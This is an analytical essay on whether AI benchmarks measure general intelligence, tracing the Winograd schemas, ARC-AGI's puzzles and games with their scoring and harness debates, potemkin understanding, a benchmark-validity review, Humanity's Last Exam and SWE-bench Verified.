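Most people play chess badly, but nearly everyone can work out what a pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), proposed a test of this ability as an alternative to Turing's. They wanted one that was easy to mark and that a machine couldn't pass with jokes and evasions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences such as these:

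- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and to the suitcase in the second. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published a similar pair of sentences about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated it.

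Each contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it will score 50% on average. The same is true of any rule that ignores the swapped word.

A program could still exploit the swapped word. Levesque and colleagues gave the example of women who stopped taking some pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could get both versions right without reading the rest of the sentence. The researchers told anyone writing schemas to avoid such pairs, and to make the questions "Google-proof", so that counting which words occur together in a large body of text wouldn't reveal the answer. No rule guaranteed this, so it depended on schema writers noticing every clue that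 a machine might find.

In its strongest form, the claim of "The Winograd Schema Challenge" is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. The paper prefers to defend a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. The paper predicts that a successful system would need knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, on the grounds that using such knowledge is the only plausible explanation of how people answer. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow that a machine would have to answer the same way.

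### From 58% to 90%

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published fiction and non-fiction, because these were easier to collect than proper schemas. A system needed at least 90% to win. The best scored 58%, and only after the organisers corrected for punctuation it had mishandled. No system qualified for the second round, so the organisers never used the schemas they had prepared.

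Three years later, language models were close to human level. In May 2019, a model from Vid Kocijan and his colleagues scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. People had scored about 92% on a subset of the same sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history. Its co-authors include two of the three people who wrote the 2012 proposal.

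"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" concludes that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, as its designers had hoped, but did not adequately test common sense. The main reason it gives is that the designers had assumed machines would have to solve the problem the way people do. Models trained on huge amounts of text had learned enough about language to pick the right noun, but there was little evidence that they could use common sense reliably elsewhere. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation of why it was right. The schemas also left out most of common sense. They hardly touched on ethics or crafts such as knitting, and only one involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs.

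Leaked answers may have helped, since the standard set had been on the web for years, although the original proposal called for hidden questions. But leaks can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2019 a system scored 89% on a variant called WNLI, whose test questions came from a previously unreleased collection.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reached 90.1%, suspected that their own result was too good. In *WinoGrande*, they cite an earlier finding that simple word associations are enough to answer 13.5% of the original questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. Because people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees, a program can guess that "it" is the roof when the word is "repaired". Still, a program that got all of these questions right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%,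 so if shortcuts explain most of the 90%, they must be subtler.

Sakaguchi and colleagues looked for shortcuts in Winograd-style questions by paying online workers to write tens of thousands of new ones. They used a language model called RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers. Then they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, discarded questions that the classifiers answered correctly at least 75% of the time, and repeated the process. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can answer both versions correctly by matching the positive words "loved" and "exciting" and the negative words "ignored" and "dull". Swapping a word doesn't prevent this shortcut, because the shortcut relies on the swapped word.

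On the 12,282 questions left after filtering, people scored 94%. RoBERTa scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data it had, compared with 90.1% on the original schemas. The drop suggests that shortcuts had inflated the earlier score. But the filter could not distinguish questions RoBERTa had solved by a shortcut from those it had understood, and it removed both. Any model would score lower without the questions it found easiest, so we can't infer from the size of the drop how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

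Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of the surviving questions were poor. In one, the text mentions "square tablecloths" and the reader must then say whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. A system called UNICORN soon scored about 91% on WinoGrande after extra training on such questions. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), so a model can do well without that extra training. Kocijan and colleagues' doubts about common sense concerned models from 2022 and earlier, and don't show that later models lack it.

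### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Some people see a pattern in which machines do something that was supposed to require intelligence and critics then decide that it didn't. Musser writes that the field redrew the boundary between people and machines after chess, Go and chatbots, each time to keep the two apart. The technology writer Deni Ellis Béchard likewise says in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that we "constantly move the targets for AGI". Others reply that each success showed that the task had never been a sufficient test. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports the researcher Valerio Capraro as saying that those who announce AGI are the ones who have moved the definition, from robustness and generalisation to agreement with benchmarks.

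One way to tell these readings apart is to check when people stated the limits of the test. People who said beforehand that a machine might pass without the ability in question are not changing their standard when they repeat the point afterwards. We should be more suspicious of those who discovered the limits only after a machine had passed.

Some critics of the Winograd schemas gave specific warnings that proved right. In February 2011, eight years before the 90% result, Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. That year Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve them, which is more or less what Kocijan did. In 2012 Craig Boutilier, an AI researcher, asked the test's designers whether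 a pass alone would really convince them that a system was intelligent. Kocijan and colleagues published these warnings after the 90% result, and they don't say how many other people expected the test to hold up.

Chess is a better case for the other side. Hofstadter's prediction was in print for 17 years before he withdrew it. By then Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov and everyone could see how it played, though it did not beat him in a match until 1997. Davis recalls finding the prediction far-fetched in 1979, but says this may be hindsight. After dropping chess, Hofstadter pointed to music and literature as arts that require a soul. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the same 1996 article what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, which a machine has since mastered too.

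John Searle dismissed Deep Blue as "a hunk of junk" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Nobody could accuse him of changing his standard after the machine won, since his Chinese room argument was older than Deep Blue. But his objection applies equally to every program, so it doesn't help us judge whether chess is a good test.

An objection raised after a machine passes a test can still be right. Hofstadter changed his mind after seeing the evidence, as people should, and Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate is. We can use the timing of an objection to judge how far to trust the critic about the next test. To find out whether the old test was sufficient, we have to work out what else the machine should be able to do if it has the ability, preferably in advance, and check whether it can. *Summits and Goalposts* makes a related point about François Chollet, who set out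 a definition of intelligence in 2019, before machines could do well on the puzzles he based on it. Harder puzzles that apply the same definition don't obviously move the goalposts.

A narrow system's success at a task is evidence that the task isn't sufficient for general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a generally intelligent machine could do without the ability. We already knew that beating the world chess champion isn't necessary for intelligence, because almost everyone would lose to Kasparov. But learning the rules of chess and playing a passable game might well be necessary for a machine with the breadth of an educated adult. The case for necessity is stronger for the schemas, which most English speakers find easy. A system that reads English but can't tell whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big lacks something that a general intelligence would have, and the poor scores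 in 2016 were good evidence that those six systems lacked it.

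## ARC-AGI: a test its makers say does not prove AGI

Deep Blue won at chess partly because its designers had built a lot of chess knowledge into it. François Chollet argued in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", that developers can do much the same with any skill. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation to run competitions based on Chollet's test. Its *ARC-AGI Series* summarises his argument that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge of a task, can "buy" a high level of skill. The system's score then reflects the developer's budget and ingenuity much more than the system's ability to cope with something new.

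Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from what it already knew (its priors) and what it has seen of the task (its experience). The definition also accounts for how far new tasks differ from anything the system has met before. If two people drive equally well, but one needed ten lessons and the other three hundred, the difference in how efficiently they learned is what Chollet means by intelligence. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize rejects economic definitions of AGI because they measure skill rather than how efficiently a system acquires it.

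A test of learning has to control for what the candidates already know. A test in English would favour whoever had read the most English, so ARC-AGI uses no language. It relies only on what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, which people have at birth or pick up very early. This includes knowing that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things act with a purpose.

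### From grid puzzles to o3

Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that the black cells enclosed by green are yellow. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning.

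Programs did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% by trying vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved at almost everything else but stayed poor at these puzzles. In the 2024 competition, one entry reached 53.5% by training a model further during the test on the examples given in the puzzles.

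ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet wrote in the same announcement that passing the test did not mean achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

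ARC Prize (2025) then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. Language models without added reasoning scored 0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. But by December the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026.

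On 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's Grand Prize with a system that scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles while running offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal counted four teams above the 85% threshold in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has at most five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the keys do and how to win. They might find that one key moves a block, that walls stop it, and that the level ends when the block reaches a matching shape. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and don't use green to mean "go".

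The first level is easy, and in later levels the player must combine what they have learned so far. The designers checked that random key presses would almost never win a level after the first. There are 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

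To get a human baseline, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, without practice. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

It then took the median number of moves among the people who completed each level. If that number is *h* and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

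The score is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves. If the human count is 10, an AI that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio were not squared, an AI that took 20 moves would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

ARC Prize originally capped the score for each level at 100% and used the second-best person as the baseline. In April 2026 it raised the cap to 115%, so that an AI that was fast on one level could make up for being slightly slow on another. It also switched the baseline to the median person, because one person's lucky choice could otherwise set the standard. A game's total still can't exceed 100%. To save money, official runs also stop once the AI has used five times the human number of moves. An AI that needed 100 moves in the example would therefore actually get nothing.

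Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores

$$\frac{1+2+3}{15} = 40\%$$

An AI that finishes all five levels but takes 58% more moves than people on each also scores 40%. The first AI couldn't work out the harder levels, while this one worked out every level but a bit slowly, and we would need the replays to tell the two apart.

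### The scores

At launch, humans scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and frontier AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best of the four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two successors did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Within six months of the launch, a model had an almost perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports 62.7% in the "Standard" harness and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness. In the first, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long. Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

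| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores are on the semi-private games. The Standard scores from October onwards come from Faisal's account of the December results. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the lower Standard score implies that this result used the adapter.

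OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this comparison in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still remarkable.

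### Missing ability or withheld memory?

OpenAI had objected to the 7.8% when it was new. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, traces the low score of a model that could solve open problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game to two causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so Sol gradually lost its earlier moves as well.

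Bigio and Sanders changed both settings to the ones OpenAI uses in its own products, which keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model no longer had to work out the game again at every turn, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize kept its harness bare because, its paper argues, a real AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding", and a harness full of clever strategies measures the intelligence of whoever wrote it. But remembering your own plan isn't a strategy for a particular game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and machines received identical information. This may be true of the instructions, but the human testers could also remember their plans from one key press to the next.

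Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowing general settings "available to all API users", meaning anyone who connects their own software to the model. He accepts that different companies' models may then run with different settings, as long as the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

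In the Standard harness's defense, it tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model could write down its plan, as a careful person with a bad memory would. A model that doesn't has a real weakness, but not the one the games were supposed to reveal. From medium to maximum reasoning effort, Astra's score in the Standard harness rose from 38.6% to 62.7%, while in the adapter it was above 98% at every setting. This suggests that extra thinking in the Standard harness mostly makes up for what the model has lost.

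TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That complicates OpenAI's explanation a little, because at that setting the model should have no private reasoning to lose. The better record of past moves may matter as much as the saved reasoning.

Sol probably scored low mostly because its memory was withheld. It did nearly three times as well on the same games with memory. The harness also affects which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but loses to it in the adapter. Anyone judging whether a model lacks an ability should look at its best score under settings that weren't designed for the games.

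### Would every general intelligence pass?

Chollet argues that the games are a necessary test for AGI because ordinary people can learn them without training, and an AGI can learn whatever people can. When ARC Prize released its human data, before Astra, it presented the dataset as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

The phrase "humans score 100%" makes it easy to miss a gap in the argument. ARC Prize showed that at least two people finished each game, though not necessarily the same two. It didn't show that anyone could finish every game, let alone that most people could.

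Most people would probably fall well short. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck on it, so the "median person" is the median of those who completed the level. Bigio and Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

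If an AGI had to score 100%, most of the people in the San Francisco test centre would not be generally intelligent. A necessary test needs a pass mark that ordinary people can reach, which here would be somewhere below 48%. The launch scores were so far below this that they would be strong evidence against those models being generally intelligent, if the harness had been fair. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its memory restored is close enough to the average person's score that it is weak evidence either way. GPT-6 Astra scores above 48% in either harness, although on different games.

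The models also receive the 4,096 cells as text, while people see a coloured picture. A blind person who had to listen to a list of cell colours might do terribly, and we wouldn't question that person's intelligence. ARC Prize replies that the format can't be what limits the models, because with a suitable harness Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game through the same interface. That result shows the format doesn't make a high score impossible, but it could still make the games harder to learn, in which case a moderately low score would be weaker evidence of a missing ability.

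### Could something else pass?

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game without learning anything. The program replays moves that people made earlier, much as Block's machine repeats sentences that its programmers thought of. The table of stored moves is small enough to build because there are only 25 public games and they don't change. ARC Prize therefore excludes public games from its official leaderboard and makes the private ones different.

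Keeping the puzzles hidden didn't fully protect the earlier versions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the grids as arrays of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. ARC Prize concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, whether or not Google intended it.

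Gemini could have learned that 3 means green without seeing the answers, because the public puzzles had been on the web for years. Knowing the colour code also doesn't help you find a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize worries about a subtler shortcut, in which a developer repeatedly has a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden ones will be very different from something the model has already practised. The score would then reflect skill gained from heavy training, which Chollet designed the test to exclude. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments on reworded questions suggest that such practice helps with new items on the same test but may not carry over to other tests.

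The people who build a harness can also supply intelligence that the model lacks. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on the other games. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize calls this clear evidence that hand-built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

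The evidence is less clear than that. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from, so the harness did carry over very well to one new game. Some of the contrast may also come from the games' difficulty, since bp35 was one of the two public games that people found hardest, while half of those who tried tr87 finished it.

A more recent harness worked much more widely. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, scored 95.35% on the same 25 games. The researchers reran games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Even so, the model seems to have been capable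 of most of what it took to play well, once someone had told it to work like a scientist. It is hard to say whether that instruction should count as part of the model's intelligence or the researchers'. Chollet would presumably say that an AGI should think of working this way without help.

Systems that nobody would call generally intelligent have also done surprisingly well:

- In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture won with 12.58%. That beats GPT-5.6 Sol's official score a year later, though on only three hidden games.
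- Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It is more than 5,000 times smaller than the LLaMa model in the 2025 Turing test.
- Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system that runs an open model on limited hardware, without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes this to many separate choices of design and training, which is a fair description of how one buys skill.

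GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is much better evidence than any of these, because the games were hidden and differed from the public ones, and the adapter's settings were not specific to the test. Astra also does not seem to have reached that score by blind search. ARC Prize examined its play and found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This should reassure anyone who shares Block's concern with how a machine produces its behaviour.

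It also counts against the April 2026 paper's claim that models, unlike humans, could reason well only in areas their training had covered thoroughly. If the hidden games are really new, Astra is much less limited than that claim implies. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it did. A good way to find out would be to test Astra on something equally unfamiliar that doesn't look like a grid game.

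ARC Prize has a different reason for not calling Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance, unlike the real world. A system could learn every game quickly and still be slow to learn to calm an angry customer or run a kitchen. The foundation calls Astra a "step-function change" and a sign of real progress towards generalisation, but the test covers only a small part of what people can learn.

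Even within the games, Astra may not learn as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize deliberately reduced efficiency to the number of moves, so the score doesn't count thinking between moves or anything the model read in training. By that measure Astra beats the median person, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $15 to $20 a game, and calculates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity on one. Chollet's definition mentions both priors and experience, but the score measures only a little of the experience and none of the priors.

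### The residual gap

ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. As AI improves, the foundation looks for something else that is easy for people but hard for machines, and builds the next test around it. The paper calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

ARC Prize announced its plan in advance, though it looks like moving the goalposts. When o3 did well in 2024, Chollet said that passing did not mean a system was AGI, and the foundation says it gave the same warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Its publicity has sometimes been less careful. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* took its headline from the foundation's own description of the new test. Chollet also said then that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize stood by this after Astra.

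Changing the benchmark doesn't make the definition impossible to meet, because the definition stays the same. But "any skill" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no list of successes can prove that a system meets the definition, though a single failure can show that it doesn't. In 2024 Chollet suggested that testing could stop when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

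That is a reasonable standard, provided we treat it as a matter of probability. Suppose a system fails 5% of all the kinds of task that ordinary people can easily learn. The chance that it passes 60 kinds chosen at random is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$$

A clean run of 60 would therefore be good evidence that the system fails less than 5% of them. ARC Prize's designers deliberately look for weaknesses instead of choosing at random, which makes a clean run more impressive. It also makes a low first score less informative, because they would not have released the test if machines had done well on it. The 0.26% score at launch showed that a gap existed between machines and humans, but not how much of human ability the machines lacked.

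How long each gap takes to close may be a better guide. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years. GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months after the test launched, and Astra did the same on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months. If ARC-AGI-4 is beaten within a few weeks, and ARC Prize then struggles to think of a fifth version, it will be hard to argue that much of a gap remains.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that need new ideas. Current systems may really have this weakness, although the organisers acknowledge a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They see such work as exhausting a problem that someone has already formalised.

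But an invention test could be less persuasive than the earlier versions. Chollet's argument for necessity depends on ordinary people passing without training, and most people have never had an important new idea in any field. ARC Prize might find small acts of invention that nearly everyone can manage, such as making up a good rule for a new game. But if its paid testers can't do the tasks, a machine that fails ARC-AGI-4 may still have all the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

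## Exams and coding tests: when a high score fails to carry over

ARC Prize keeps school knowledge out of its puzzles so that nobody can pass by studying. Most benchmarks instead use exam questions or professional tasks, because such tests have long worked for assessing people.

A pharmacy exam might contain a hundred questions, yet we trust the people who pass it to handle thousands of drugs. This is reasonable because the study that taught them those hundred answers nearly always taught them much more. Among people, exam scores correlate with abilities that the exam didn't test. A language model gets its answers differently, so we can't assume that a high score means it has those abilities too.

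Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Candidates sit it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A person who can solve these problems can also cope with awkward numbers, if more slowly, but a language model might not, because language models have struggled with arithmetic on larger numbers.

### Potemkin understanding

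*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) puts this idea into mathematical form. Suppose you want to know whether someone understands what a haiku is. You can't ask about every poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, such as thinking that the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. A few well-chosen questions will reveal any of these mistakes.

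Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation $f^*$, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of all interpretations that a human might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \implies \ f = f^*$$

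A keystone is therefore a sufficient test of understanding only for humans. A model might answer every question in $S$ correctly using an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$ that gives wrong answers to other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that a keystone is valid for language models if the ways models might interpret a concept are the same as the ways humans might. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. A model doesn't have to share every human misunderstanding, as long as it has no others that the questions would miss. But nobody has a list of the ways a model can misunderstand haikus, so researchers have to look for them by experiment.

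Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

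The models got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong, and they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it is scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

In a second experiment, each model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded answers to them, some deliberately wrong. The failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, meaning that about 31% of the grades were inconsistent with the models' own answers. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model can also approve its own mistakes.

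Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid such mistakes, but they didn't measure how people do on these tasks. Their judgment is surely right about simple rhymes. It is less clearly right about other concepts, since plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in correct iambic pentameter.

The researchers also tried harder keystones, which required some correct classifications as well as a definition. These predicted later success only slightly better. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 95% of the time would do so in only about 60% of cases ($0.95^{10}$).

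All the models are about two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But whatever the rates are, an exam's success with people is no evidence that it works on machines until someone has checked whether machines fail in the same ways.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers do much of this checking. Bean and colleagues studied how designers justify their tests, starting from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the experts answered a fixed list of questions about what it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

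Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Most articles therefore offered no direct evidence that scores carried over outside the test. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many differences between models might have been due to chance.

Benchmark designers often chose questions because they were easy to obtain. About one benchmark in eight relied entirely on these convenience samples, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. If a model scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions, we can expect it to score about 95% on the rest of the pool. We can't be sure of that with a convenience sample. Even a random sample only lets us predict scores on questions of the same kind, so a high score on medical questions doesn't show that a model could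 treat a patient.

These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also weighted an obscure benchmark the same as one that every company reports, and it stopped at 2024.

Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include defining what a benchmark measures and what it leaves out, and choosing tasks that represent everything it is supposed to measure. Designers should separately measure skills the benchmark isn't meant to test, such as answering in a required format. They should also vary the wording of questions, because small changes can alter a model's answers, and explain the weaknesses of any old data they reuse. This is good advice, but it mostly helps us infer whether a model has the ability a benchmark is named after, not whether it also has the other abilities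 we would expect in a person who had that one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to be the last academic exam of its kind that AI would need. Experts around the world wrote its 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, all with short or multiple-choice answers that a computer can mark. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low early scores.

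The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. OpenAI's research agent had reached 26% by that February (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*). Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That is about 66 points higher than the best score less than two years earlier, though the tools may account for some of the increase.

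Every question on the test has a known answer, so a model that scored 100% would not have gone beyond what people know. McKenna misread the score when he suggested that AI might be over a quarter of the way to surpassing the limits of human knowledge.

Phan and colleagues were more careful, writing that high accuracy on their exam would show "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and cutting-edge scientific knowledge, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* quotes this sentence but overlooks the word "alone", taking it to mean that a high score is "in no way indicative" of AGI. Phan and colleagues deny that the exam is a sufficient test, but a high score could still be some evidence of AGI.

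It isn't a necessary test either, since a brilliant chemist would presumably fail most of the questions outside chemistry. Nor can we calibrate it on people in the usual way, because nobody scores 74% across all these subjects, so we can't examine what else such a person could do. Someone who can answer a very hard question in topology can often do research in topology, but largely because people learn such material by training as researchers, whereas a model could have learned it by reading.

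Models can now do some research. Some models have solved open problems in mathematics, which is much better evidence of research ability than any exam result, since there were no known answers to learn.

### How SWE-bench Verified marks code

Programming tests look more like real work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that a human programmer had already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of changes. The patch must then pass every test in two automated sets that the model hasn't seen. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the patch works. Those in the second check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before.

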